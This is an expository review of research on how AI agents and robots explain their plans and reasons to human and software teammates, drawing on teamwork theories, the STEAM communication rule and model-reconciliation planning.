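# Proactive explanation between AI teammates

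## Explaining oneself to a teammate before being asked

A proactive explanation is a reason that someone gives for their behaviour before anyone asks. People who work together often do this, mostly without noticing. For example, a cook who reaches across a colleague's bench might mention that the sauce is about to burn. Software agents and robots do it only if their designers build it in, and the designers must decide what the machine should explain, to whom, and how often. Research on those choices draws on studies of human teams, on automated planning, and on explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people.

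Explainable AI began with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that reasoned from stored rules to a diagnosis or a piece of advice. They typically served one user at a time, who wanted to know how the program had reached its conclusion. A teammate, by contrast, has their own work to do and may need the reason before the agent acts. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, repeats earlier researchers' rules for machines that act as "team players". Among them, an agent must signal its status and intentions to its teammates, help to manage the team's attention, and help to limit the effort of coordination. These rules are in tension, because every signal takes up some attention.

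### What an agent has to tell

In this literature, an agent is a system that senses its environment, reasons about its observations and goals, and acts. A teammate is a person or another agent working towards the same goal. People and software differ in how much effort a message takes them and how they can use it, so a finding about one kind of teammate may not hold for the other.

An agent's internal state consists of the beliefs, goals, intentions, plans, preferences and confidence that produce its actions. Many of the agents in this field follow the Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) architecture, which stores several of these separately. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of the world. Goals are the outcomes it is trying to bring about. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to, rather than one it merely prefers. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention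 Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes how a robot commits to a plan. Each plan in the robot's library has a trigger, a condition and a series of steps. When an event matches the trigger and the robot's beliefs satisfy the condition, the robot adopts the plan as its intention. In the paper's example, a user asks a kitchen robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher and sees it drive straight past them. The user cannot see that the robot believes the dishwasher door is closed and plans to open it first, because it cannot open the door with its hands full.

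Some agents do not hold beliefs and goals in a form they can report. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, distinguish deliberative agents, which plan with a model of the world, from reactive agents, which respond to each stimulus without one. A reactive agent's behaviour also has causes, but its designers cannot explain it simply by printing a belief.

Hidden states matter more the more interdependent team members are, meaning the more one member's success depends on what another does. Interdependent members do better if they can predict each other, which requires a shared mental model, or overlapping knowledge of the task and of one another. *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) divides this knowledge into facts about the task, such as how much of it remains, and facts about the team, such as what each member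 can do and currently intends. It argues that agents need to supply more facts about the team than people do. People can guess roughly how fast a human teammate works and how much they remember, but software agents vary too much for such guesses.

### Two test tasks

Blocks World for Teams (BW4T) is a game in which two or more players, human or software, search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order as fast as they can. Players cannot see one another, and they see only the blocks in the room they are in. They coordinate through a chat window. Its designers, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, restricted what players can see so that they would have to coordinate in words (*RT4T*, 2015).

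Carroll and colleagues (2019) introduced the game Overcooked-AI in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, dish up the soup and serve it for a reward that both receive. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) classes the game as fully observable, meaning that each player sees the whole kitchen. A cook therefore doesn't need to report its position, but its partner still has to guess which pot it is heading for.

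An experiment by Johnson and colleagues in BW4T illustrates the trouble an uncommunicative agent causes. Twenty-four students each played with a software partner at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level the student steered both players, and at the highest the partner decided which room to search and which block to fetch. The partner made no mistakes and reported only that it had finished an assigned task. The students found the most autonomous version the least demanding to work with, but felt least aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both players ended up carrying a block of the same colour almost only in that version, and the student much more often ran into a doorway that the partner was blocking.

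The effect on speed is less clear. Completion times did not differ significantly between the levels of autonomy. Johnson and colleagues note that the most autonomous version was not the fastest for 83% of the students, but with four versions, chance alone would give 75%. No version of the partner explained itself, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of an opaque partner but not how much explanations would reduce them.

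### Three kinds of message

Suppose the next block to deliver in BW4T is orange, and a software agent tells its human partner, "I am going to room B3." This is a status report, a message about what the agent is doing or has observed, without the reason. If the agent instead writes "I am going to room B3 to search for an orange block", the message is a proactive explanation, because the agent gives the goal behind its move before being asked. If the agent sends only the first message and gives the same reason after its partner asks "Why B3?", that is a query-based explanation.

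The extra words can change what the partner does. The partner learns to stay out of B3 from either message, but learns only from the explanation that the agent has taken on the orange block, and so can start looking for the next colour in the sequence. A partner who has just seen an orange block in A1 can also infer from the explanation that the agent does not know about it, because the agent that Harbers and colleagues built searches a room only when it knows of no block it could pick up. The partner can then tell the agent where the block is.

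Software teammates often exchange messages in a fixed format. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) describe a message language for teams of people and machines in which each message has a label for its purpose, such as "inform" or "query", and a field for the message it replies to. A status report and a proactive explanation would both carry the label "inform" and differ only in content. A query-based explanation would also carry that label, but its reply field would refer to a query.

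### The drone that did not fly straight

*Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that may drop or change the goals people give them, either for safety or because they lack fuel. Its running example is a delivery drone with a remote operator. The operator tells the drone to take a package to a drop-off point and return to its starting position, and the direct route crosses water. If the drone flies straight there and back, it does what the operator expected and has little to explain.

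In a second version, the drone considers flying over water dangerous, but the operator does not know this. The drone takes a slightly longer route around the water. At the debriefing, the operator asks whether it was pursuing another goal, and the drone says no. The operator then asks whether this was the most efficient plan, and the drone replies that it was the most direct route given its preferences. Both answers are true, but they explain almost nothing about the detour. The operator learns the reason only after asking why the drone did not just fly over the water.

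In a third version, the operator does know that the drone avoids water. The drone reaches the water's edge, finds a large fire across its path, and turns to go clockwise around the water. After the delivery, it discovers that it has less fuel than expected and that the only feasible way home is over the water. It still prefers to avoid water but now intends to cross it. The operator cannot see the fire and knows only that the drone reversed direction and later crossed the water it was supposed to avoid. Dannenhauer and colleagues point out that an observer could reasonably conclude that the drone had picked up a second package where it turned and dropped it off near the top of the water. An operator who accepts that explanation will not ask why the drone turned.

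The questions below follow Dannenhauer and colleagues, who mention that the drone could offer proactive explanations but do not write any out. The messages in the last column are therefore illustrative.

| What the drone does | What the operator must think to ask afterwards | What the drone could send first |
|---|---|---|
| Flies around the water | Why didn't you just fly over it? | Before take-off: "I will go around the water, because I consider flying over it dangerous." |
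| Breaks off and goes clockwise | Why did you stop flying towards the drop-off? | At the fire: "A fire is blocking my path, so I am going around the other way." |
| Comes home across the water | Why did you return over the water? | At the drop-off: "I am low on fuel, so I will fly back over the water." |

In the second version, one message before take-off would have made the whole debriefing unnecessary. In the third, the drone would need to send a message at each change of plan, since it cannot warn of a fire it has not yet met. Even then, some questions would remain. Dannenhauer and colleagues have the operator ask why the drone did not cut north over the water as soon as it saw the fire. At that point, the drone still planned to avoid the water and had not yet found itself short of fuel. To answer every such question in advance, it would have to explain all the routes it did not take.

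### What each form costs

A query-based explanation happens only if the teammate notices that something is off, suspects there is a reason worth hearing, and asks a question that brings it out. The agent also has to record its decisions or be able to reconstruct them. Dannenhauer and colleagues wonder how many discarded plans an agent should store if it has carried out thousands of actions since its operator last spoke to it. They also doubt that people will always ask. An operator with tens or hundreds of questions may decide the robot is untrustworthy and stop using it instead of asking them.

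In exchange, a question tells the agent what the asker is missing. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how much that is worth with an agent that fetches coffee. It can go to the kitchen, for which it needs a staff card (its own or a colleague's), to the office of a colleague named Ann, or to a shop. It picks up its own card and heads for the kitchen. To the question "why did you get your own card?" the full answer has six parts:

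- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had a card of its own;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was out of her office;
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's;
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why the agent took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two of the six parts of the explanation are relevant, namely that it had its own card and that it prefers to use it. An agent that explains itself before being asked has no question to narrow the explanation, so it must guess which of the six parts its teammate lacks.

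To explain itself before being asked, an agent has to guess what its teammate needs to know, which requires a model of the teammate. van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that the agent can base this guess on what the teammate has asked for in the past, what it knows of the teammate's current task, or its own expectation that it will soon need help from a teammate who is up to date. An agent can also explain itself only when its behaviour is likely to surprise the teammate. The teammate is left wondering if the agent explains too little, and has to read it all if the agent explains too much. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, criticise earlier methods for ignoring this mental effort and expecting people to absorb an explanation of any length. Mueller and colleagues also note that explaining what someone already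 understands can suggest to them that they have not understood it.

For this reason, some designers treat silence as a choice in its own right. In *ProACT* (2026), an agent in a group conversation chooses at every turn whether to stay silent or address the group, and interrupting people who are getting on well by themselves counts as a fault. But silence is hard to interpret. An operator who hears nothing from a drone cannot tell whether all is going to plan or the drone has misjudged what the operator would want to know. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) observes that a decision not to act leaves nothing visible to attach an explanation to, and that researchers know little about how users interpret such decisions.

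How readily an agent should explain itself unasked depends partly on the connection and on whether its teammate is a person or a program. Van Diggelen and colleagues would have the agent send relevant information whenever it can over an unreliable connection, because the teammate may not get a chance to ask. Over a good connection, the agent can wait until the teammate is less busy. A long message doesn't take up a program's attention as it would a person's, but the program needs a rule for using the reason it receives. For example, the BW4T agent of Harbers and colleagues moves on to the next block when its partner announces a delivery. Learning the partner's motive as well would not change the agent's behavior unless it had a rule that took the motive into account.

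### Prediction, coordination and trust

Harbers and colleagues give two reasons to expect explanations to help a team. First, people who know more about an agent's plans can predict what it will do and fit their own actions around it. Second, people who understand more of its reasons will trust it more, and people act on a teammate's announcements only if they believe them. Each step in these arguments needs its own test. Experimenters can test prediction by asking people what the agent will do next. They can measure coordination through completion times, duplicated work and blocked doorways. They can measure trust by how far people rely on the agent, though more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it.

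In practice, an explanation can help in one respect and not in another. When Harbers and colleagues tested their explaining agent with people, participants reported a better idea of what the agent was doing, but the teams finished no sooner. Sado and colleagues cite a study by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations that users considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict the system. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* warns that an explanation can raise trust or reliance without helping anyone check whether the AI is right. For a team, that may be worse than no explanation, since the members rely more on the agent but are no better at catching its mistakes. Winikoff tested whether explaining helped at all and found no clear benefit; in some situations people did worse with a full explanation than with none. Those explanations answered "why" questions, however,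 and a short message at the right moment might work better, or it might work worse because nobody asked for it.

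## What formal theories of teamwork require an agent to tell

An agent that avoids needless interruptions still has to know which messages its team cannot do without. Formal theories of teamwork, most of them from the 1990s, define acting as a team in terms of what the members must believe and want, and try to derive from this what each member has to tell the others.

### Why good intentions do not make a convoy

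*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins by contrasting ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate through signs and rules, but only the drivers in a convoy are doing something together. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) returns to this contrast.

Suppose driver A is to lead driver B until B knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. These intentions don't ensure that they drive as a convoy. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the intention to lead, and nothing stops him from speeding off. If B recognises the way, he has what he wanted and can pull over.

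Even if neither of these things happens, the possibility causes problems, because each driver can see what the other does but has to guess why. When B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and hesitate to stop.

### The joint persistent goal

The remedy that Levesque and colleagues propose is a commitment that neither driver can simply drop in private. It rests on mutual belief. Two agents mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Agents x and y have a joint persistent goal to achieve p if three conditions hold:

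1. They mutually believe that p is currently false.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
3. They go on mutually believing that each holds p as a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

Here q is the reason for having the goal, so the goal is irrelevant if q is false. In the convoy, q might be that B still wants to go home tonight.

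An agent holds p as a weak goal if it does not yet believe that p is true and wants it to be. It also holds p as a weak goal if it believes that p is true, or can never be true, and wants the team to mutually believe this. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) adds the case where the agent has found the goal irrelevant and has committed to making that mutually known.

The duty to tell follows from the third condition. Suppose A realises that he cannot find B's house. He can't pursue what he believes to be impossible, so he no longer wants to complete the convoy, and the joint persistent goal has lapsed. But A's weak goal stays in force until he and B mutually believe that the convoy is impossible, and B doesn't know this yet. A's weak goal can now only be to let B know, and he has to keep trying until B does, normally by sending a message. The same argument applies if A finds the goal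 achieved or, with Tambe's addition, irrelevant.

B is not allowed to drop the goal just because he suspects that A has dropped it. He may waste some effort by continuing, but he can count on A to tell him if the goal is hopeless. If both drivers quit as soon as they had doubts, every misunderstanding would break up the convoy.

The theory requires teammates to reach mutual belief, which doesn't always take a message. Two cooks in Overcooked-AI both see the soup leave the kitchen, so neither has to announce it. Mutual belief is harder to reach when teammates cannot see each other, because any message can get lost, including a confirmation or the confirmation of that confirmation. Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach it. Working systems usually require only that an agent privately believes that everyone on the team believes the fact.

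In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue that joint behaviour does not require the full chain of beliefs, which they call common belief, and give an example without it. They argue that a variant tied to the agents' actions, "action-stamped common belief", is in a sense both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour.

### Whether the agent owes a reason

The definition requires an agent to make known that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, but not why. If A can't lead B home, he has to signal that, but he doesn't have to add that he mixed up two addresses. But the required message often gives a reason for what the agent does next. "I know my way now" explains why B is about to turn off, and B has to tell A this without being asked, so it is a proactive explanation. If B no longer wants to go home, he has to tell A, and that message is about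 the reason for the goal.

The delivery drone described earlier would have to tell its operator much less. When it meets a fire and turns around, the delivery is still possible, so a joint persistent goal does not require it to report anything. Levesque and colleagues define a joint intention slightly more strictly, requiring the agents to mutually believe throughout that they are carrying out the action together. They use this requirement to explain signals such as "ready" and "uh-huh". An operator who suspects that the drone has gone to fetch a second package may no longer believe that the original delivery is under way, so the drone would have to restore that belief. It could do so with a status report such as "I am still on my way to the drop-off", without mentioning the fire.

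An agent may need to give a fuller reason if its teammate doubts the bare fact. Levesque and colleagues note that a party to a contract must be prepared to show that it has met the goal, which is why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables. Similarly, a teammate may not accept that a goal is impossible without hearing why. In *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, Levesque also derives the elaborations and requests for clarification in working conversations from the speakers' joint intention. An elaboration can be a reason or just another detail about the task.

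### SharedPlans and the partner's success

Levesque and colleagues used their convoy example to criticise, among other accounts, an early version of Grosz and Sidner's SharedPlans theory. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, accept that this version did not account for an agent's commitment to its partner's success. Their revised theory adds that commitment, and they claim it is more general than the account of Levesque and colleagues.

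In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Kate makes an appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert jointly. For this to be a collaborative plan, they must mutually believe in a recipe for the dinner, meaning a set of actions that would produce it. Each must intend that the dinner gets made and that the other succeeds with their part. Each part also needs its own plan, either individual or shared.

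These conditions limit what Kate and Dan need to know. Both must know how they will make the dessert, but Kate does not need the details of Dan's lasagne. She needs to hear about it only where their plans could conflict, for example if both want the same pan at the same time.

The plans can also be partial. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or have chosen the recipe without deciding how to do every step. An agent with a partial plan cannot announce all of it in advance, because some of it does not exist yet. As the plan grows, the members have to agree on each further step they will take together.

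Kate cannot intend to make Dan's lasagne for him, but she can intend *that* he succeed. Suppose she notices that the oven runs hot. A joint persistent goal would not require her to tell Dan, because the dinner is still achievable and the goal's status has not changed. Her intention that he succeed does give her grounds to tell him, if she believes it would help. It also gives her grounds to share her reasons when she believes they would help him. If Kate says only that she needs the large pan at six, Dan knows to leave it free. If she adds that she needs it to fry mushrooms, he can offer her another pan that would do.

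The drawback of SharedPlans is the amount of reasoning it requires. Tambe compares how the two theories would handle an agent that learns its team has finished a step. Under joint intentions, the agent must make this known to the team. Under SharedPlans, it must first work out that the team intends to take another step and can't do so until everyone knows the last one is finished.

### STEAM and the price of a message

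Tambe built a teamwork program called STEAM that is based on joint intentions and borrows from SharedPlans. He developed it after simulated helicopter pilots failed while following hand-written coordination plans. In one exercise, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who planned an unnecessary detour around it.

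A STEAM agent that finds a joint activity finished, impossible or irrelevant tells the team if the benefit of the message outweighs the drawbacks of sending it. It can also include whatever the team needs for the next step. For example, a pilot that sees a tank on the route home tells the team to abandon the flight plan and evade the tank, and adds the tank's position and direction. This message is a proactive explanation because it gives the reason for the change. But the amount of detail depends on which facts the designers have marked as necessary for evading the tank.

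*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out that joint intentions theory does not lay down a precise policy for communicating. Agents in Jennings's version announce that they have achieved the joint goal as soon as they believe it. STEAM agents first ask whether the message is worth sending. Tambe's calculation for a fact F that ends a joint activity uses four quantities, all measured for the team as a whole:

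- B is the benefit of ending the activity.
- τ is the probability that the team does not already know F.
- C_mt is the cost of miscoordination if some members learn of F only later.
- C_c is the cost of communicating F.

If the agent sends the message, the team can expect B − C_c. If it stays silent, the team can expect B − τ · C_mt. The agent therefore communicates only if:

τ · C_mt > C_c

In good visibility, the pilots do not announce that they have reached a waypoint, because their teammates have probably seen it too and little harm follows if they haven't. They do announce enemy tanks, even though their teammates have probably seen those too, because the harm is serious if they haven't.

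The same comparison can guide a player in BW4T, although Tambe wrote the rule for ending joint activities, not for choosing rooms. Suppose a duplicated room search wastes 30 seconds of the team's time and a message that prevents it takes 3. If the probability of duplication without a message is 0.4, staying silent loses 0.4 × 30 = 12 seconds on average, so sending the message saves 9. If the partner can already infer which room the agent has chosen, the probability might be only 0.05. Staying silent then loses 1.5 seconds on average, which is 1.5 less than the message takes. At a probability of 0.1, both options lose the same time on average.

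An agent should likewise give a reason only if doing so is expected to save more time than it takes. Suppose that adding "to search for an orange block" to "I am going to room B3" takes another 2 seconds and prevents a further mistake, such as both players fetching an orange block, that would waste 20 seconds. If that mistake would otherwise happen with probability 0.2, the reason saves 4 seconds on average, so the agent should include it. At a probability of 0.05, it would save only 1 second on average, and the agent should leave it out.

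Tambe extends the rule to agents that are unsure what an event means. Let δ be the probability that the event ends the joint activity, and C_n the nuisance cost of a false announcement. The agent announces the end only if δ · τ · C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) · C_n. If it is unsure and C_n is high, it can send a weaker message that something threatens the activity.

Tambe tested the rule by comparing helicopter teams that followed it to "cautious" teams, which always communicated, and "reckless" teams, which communicated only when miscoordination would have very serious consequences. The cautious teams exchanged 10 to 20 times as many messages as the teams that followed the rule. In one mission, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position. In another, it managed with one or two messages until Tambe changed the scenario so that some helicopters arrived late.

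These results support choosing messages selectively, at least among simulated pilots. They do not show how much giving a reason helps by itself, though the later experiments on sharing goals and beliefs come closer. The rule also depends on rough inputs, because STEAM rates its quantities only as low, medium or high, and the designers supply the costs.

### Common ground and the basic compact

The rule also fails if the sender misjudges τ. STEAM agents estimate it partly by assuming that teammates in the same place see the same things. People who make this kind of assumption are often wrong.

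Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, develop an account of teamwork from human teams and then apply it to machines. Teammates' ability to predict one another, which Klein and colleagues call interpredictability, depends on common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the teammates share. Common ground lets a relay runner shout "stick" without explaining further. It erodes as the situation changes, so the team must keep checking and repairing it. The account builds on Clark's work on conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, describe how speakers try to establish that the other person has understood what they said, because saying it does not guarantee that.

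This work is kept going by a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to do one's share of coordinating. Members agree to be reasonably predictable, acknowledge signals, repair misunderstandings and put some of their short-term goals aside. They also agree to tell the others before they drop out, much as a joint persistent goal requires. But the compact covers the whole course of the work, including periods when nobody's goal has changed.

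Klein and colleagues describe a breakdown that waiting for questions cannot prevent. One person mistakenly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know that they are supposed to know it, so they don't ask. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

In one case described by Klein and colleagues, Gary wanted Dave to run the same programme in Vienna that he had run himself, so he asked Veronica to send Dave his presentation. She sent the slides but not the separate file of exercises, because she did not count it as part of the presentation. Gary assumed that Dave had everything, and Dave did not know that the exercises existed. Klein and colleagues doubt that asking Veronica to report back would have helped much, since she had no reason to think anything was missing. They conclude that Gary could best have avoided the problem by explaining why he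 wanted the presentation sent.

This is a stronger argument for giving reasons than joint intentions theory provides. Someone who knows the purpose of a request can notice that the request is incomplete. In the room-search calculation, an agent that wrongly assumes its partner already knows, putting τ at 0.05 when it is really 0.4, stays silent and loses an average of 9 seconds each time. It can't detect the error from its partner's silence. However, the Vienna case is an anecdote, and nobody can rerun it to see whether the explanation would have worked.

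Machines can cause the same breakdown. Klein and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which experienced pilots programmed altitude limits for an approach, then had to change runways. The automation deleted the limits, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four of the 18 pilots never noticed or understood this, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. A pilot who assumes the limits are still in place has no reason to ask about them. Simply reporting the deletion might have been enough, so the study is better evidence that automation should report changes unprompted than that it should explain them.

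Klein and colleagues did not think any machine that existed or was foreseeable at the time could fully enter into the basic compact. They expected that future agents might at best take part as a young child does, missing nuances and taking instructions too literally. That judgement predates today's language models. They still recommended the compact as a guide for designers. Clancey had objected that "teamwork" is the wrong word for what software agents do. Klein and colleagues largely agreed with him about the difference between people and machines, but kept the word because it draws designers' attention to likely breakdowns.

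Koschmann also objects to the foundations, arguing that Clark's model of common ground does not adequately explain how meaning emerges step by step between people. He doubts that the model is useful for studying mutual awareness at work. If he is right, designers cannot treat common ground as just a list of shared facts that an agent adds to when needed. Klein and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by describing common ground as a continuing process.

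### Shared goals, honest messages and known teams

A joint persistent goal exists only if both agents want the same thing and mutually believe that they do. Levesque and colleagues accept that there is no joint commitment if one party is suspicious of the other's goals. STEAM deals with disagreement by having its agents conform to a leader's choice, and Tambe leaves negotiation to future work. Agent communication standards provide refusal messages for agents that turn down requests. Klein and colleagues do not require a common goal. Drivers on a motorway, for example, have different destinations but can still signal and keep to the rules because they all want a safe journey.

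Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives no way of detecting deception. Honest mistakes can do damage too, because they assume that an agent never changes its mind once it believes a goal is impossible. If A wrongly concludes that a road is closed, the theory requires him to pass on the error until B believes it too. Giving a reason would be useful even if B trusts A completely, because B may be able to check "the bridge is closed" but not "we cannot get there".

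The theories also assume that an agent knows who is on its team. STEAM usually starts with a list of members, possible subteams and communication channels. An agent that joins strangers has no such list and no past experience with them to help it judge what they already know. Klein and colleagues again use the example of traffic, where drivers who have never met rely on conventions such as brake lights and indicators. These signals show that a car is slowing or turning, but not why.

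The theories do little to work out how much detail a recipient can absorb. Tambe's derivation assumes that every message sent informs the team, but a busy person may miss one. If a BW4T partner reads only half of the messages, the message in the room-search example prevents an average loss of 6 seconds instead of 12. Since the message takes 3 seconds, the net saving falls from 9 seconds to 3.

Klein and colleagues describe space mission controllers who listen in on a colleague's voice channel to judge whether the colleague is free before interrupting. They also cite Horvitz's work on weighing the expected benefit of interrupting a computer user against the disruption. But they offer no rule for how long an explanation should be. STEAM's C_c depends on the designers' estimate of the burden of sending a message, which for a human teammate would have to change with the length of the message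 and how busy that person is.

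## How planning systems choose what to explain and when

An agent that follows STEAM's rule can calculate whether a message is worth sending, but its designers must mark in advance which facts the message should include. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, have tried to let the agent choose the content itself. The agent compares its own model of the task with its teammate's and explains the differences that matter. Other researchers use a similar comparison to decide when to explain.

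### Correcting a teammate's model

A planner works from a model of the task, which contains the goal, the available actions, and the facts that hold at the start. Each action has a cost, effects, and preconditions that must be true before the agent can take it. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A plan is optimal if no other plan reaches the goal at a lower cost.

People judge a robot's plan by their own understanding of the task, which may differ from the robot's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives the robot two models, its own and an estimate of what its teammate believes about the task and the robot. If the robot's plan is optimal in its own model but not in the teammate's, the teammate has reason to wonder why the robot didn't choose a plan that looks better to the teammate. An explanation is a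 set of corrections to the teammate's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model too.

Chakraborti and colleagues also count corrections as explanations if they only make the plan look closer to optimal. They call an explanation *complete* if it makes the plan look optimal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on the approach, requires optimality in its definition of an explanation. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can omit information but cannot tell its teammate something it takes to be false.

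Suppose the delivery drone that avoids water gives the direct route a base penalty of 8 and the detour around the water a base penalty of 12. Its model also adds a penalty of 10 for crossing water, which the operator does not know about.

| Model | Direct route | Detour | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's | 8 + 10 = 18 | 12 | Detour |
| Operator's, before the explanation | 8 | 12 | Direct route |
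| Operator's, after the explanation | 8 + 10 = 18 | 12 | Detour |

The single correction "crossing water carries a penalty of 10" is a complete explanation. The operator may have other false beliefs, for example about how the drone's gripper works, but the drone doesn't need to correct them because this correction is enough to show that the detour is better. The drone doesn't need to give the exact penalty either. Any penalty above 4 makes the detour better, so "I consider flying over water dangerous" is enough if the operator takes the danger seriously.

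Chakraborti and colleagues include action costs in their definition of a model, so the definition covers this example. But their experiments used only missing preconditions and effects. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a later overview by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, lists differences in costs as a problem they had not yet worked on.

### How much to correct

The simplest complete explanation is the full list of differences between the two models, but it can be very long. An agent could shorten it by mentioning only the differences that concern actions in its plan, but this would fail for the drone. Its detour never crosses water, so it would leave out the penalty. A *minimally complete* explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the teammate's model.

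A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the teammate learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before driving because it might tip over otherwise. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch, so its plan is to pick up a block, tuck, drive, and put the block down. Its human teammate doesn't know any of this and expects it to drive without tucking first. Fetch can make its plan optimal in the teammate's model by explaining only that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the teammate later learns that driving also requires a crouch, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again.

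An explanation is *monotonic* if the plan stays optimal no matter which of the remaining differences the teammate learns about later. The shortest monotonic explanation for Fetch has two parts: driving requires a crouch, and tucking in the arm produces one. The extra length is more likely to be worthwhile in a team that works together for a long time.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the agent searches through possible models of its teammate:

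1. It starts from its estimate of the teammate's current model.
2. It makes one correction at a time, which gives a new candidate model for each possible correction.
3. It solves the planning problem in a candidate model and checks whether its own plan is optimal there.
4. If not, it adds further corrections, trying smaller sets before larger ones, and stops at the first set that works.

The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the agent's own model instead. The agent looks for the largest set of differences between its model and its teammate's that it can leave unexplained. Its plan must stay optimal whether the teammate later learns all, some or none of these differences. The agent then explains the remaining differences.

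Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from three standard planning problems. With ten differences between the models, the minimally complete explanations needed only two or three corrections in a block-stacking puzzle and one or two in a problem about planetary rovers. But in a logistics problem with five differences, they needed four or five, so the search left out at most one correction.

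The search is also slow. Ten differences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, and checking each one means solving a planning problem. In the block-stacking puzzle, the slowest search took about 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A drone that has to warn its operator before it turns can't wait that long. Chakraborti and colleagues tried replacing the check for optimality with simpler tests. In two of the logistics problems, this version returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five, so the plan still looked suboptimal.

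Several explanations can also tie for shortest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some of these more than others, although the theory treats them as equivalent.

### Explaining or doing what the teammate expects

The drone could avoid the need to explain by taking the route its operator expects. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* describes a planner that weighs the two options. It chooses the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

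number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan in the agent's own model

where α sets how much the extra cost matters. If the drone takes the detour, it needs one correction and pays no extra cost, for a total of 1. If it flies straight, it needs no correction but its plan costs 18 instead of 12, for a total of 6α. The drone therefore explains itself if α is above 1/6 and flies over the water if α is below that. This is a reasonable trade if the penalty stands for lost time. If it stands for danger, a low α has the drone taking a risk to save one message.

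### Testing the explanations on people

In a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot works inside a damaged building while a human commander outside has an old map that doesn't show which passages have collapsed or opened up.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to show that each route was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce explanations like the algorithm's, but in this task they did so mainly when told to be brief. More participants agreed that map corrections were necessary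 than agreed that they were sufficient. Some also compared the costs of different routes or said why the route was better than a particular alternative.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes on 12 maps were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and gave up 5 to see an explanation. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged the routes correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

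On average, the robot's optimal routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that were already optimal on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of these routes about a third of the time. The theory predicts that they wouldn't need one, because it assumes that people can find the best route on their map as reliably as the planner. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a route by hand.

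The experiment is good evidence that people can use map corrections to judge a route. It is weaker evidence that explanations improved their judgement, because there was no comparison group without access to explanations. The robot explained itself only on request, so the results do not show when it should have offered an explanation unprompted.

### Explaining before a surprise

Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) propose in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* that agents should explain themselves when they are about to surprise someone. They got the idea from watching their own agents. When an agent suddenly changed course, the researchers usually suspected a fault, then found that the agent had a good reason.

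They distinguish three purposes, or "drivers", of explanation. An agent explains to *inform* when it answers basic questions, such as where it is going, which is particularly useful while people are getting to know it. It explains to *reconcile* when its behaviour violates someone's expectations. It explains to *prime* when it needs help, so that the person knows why and can give the right kind.

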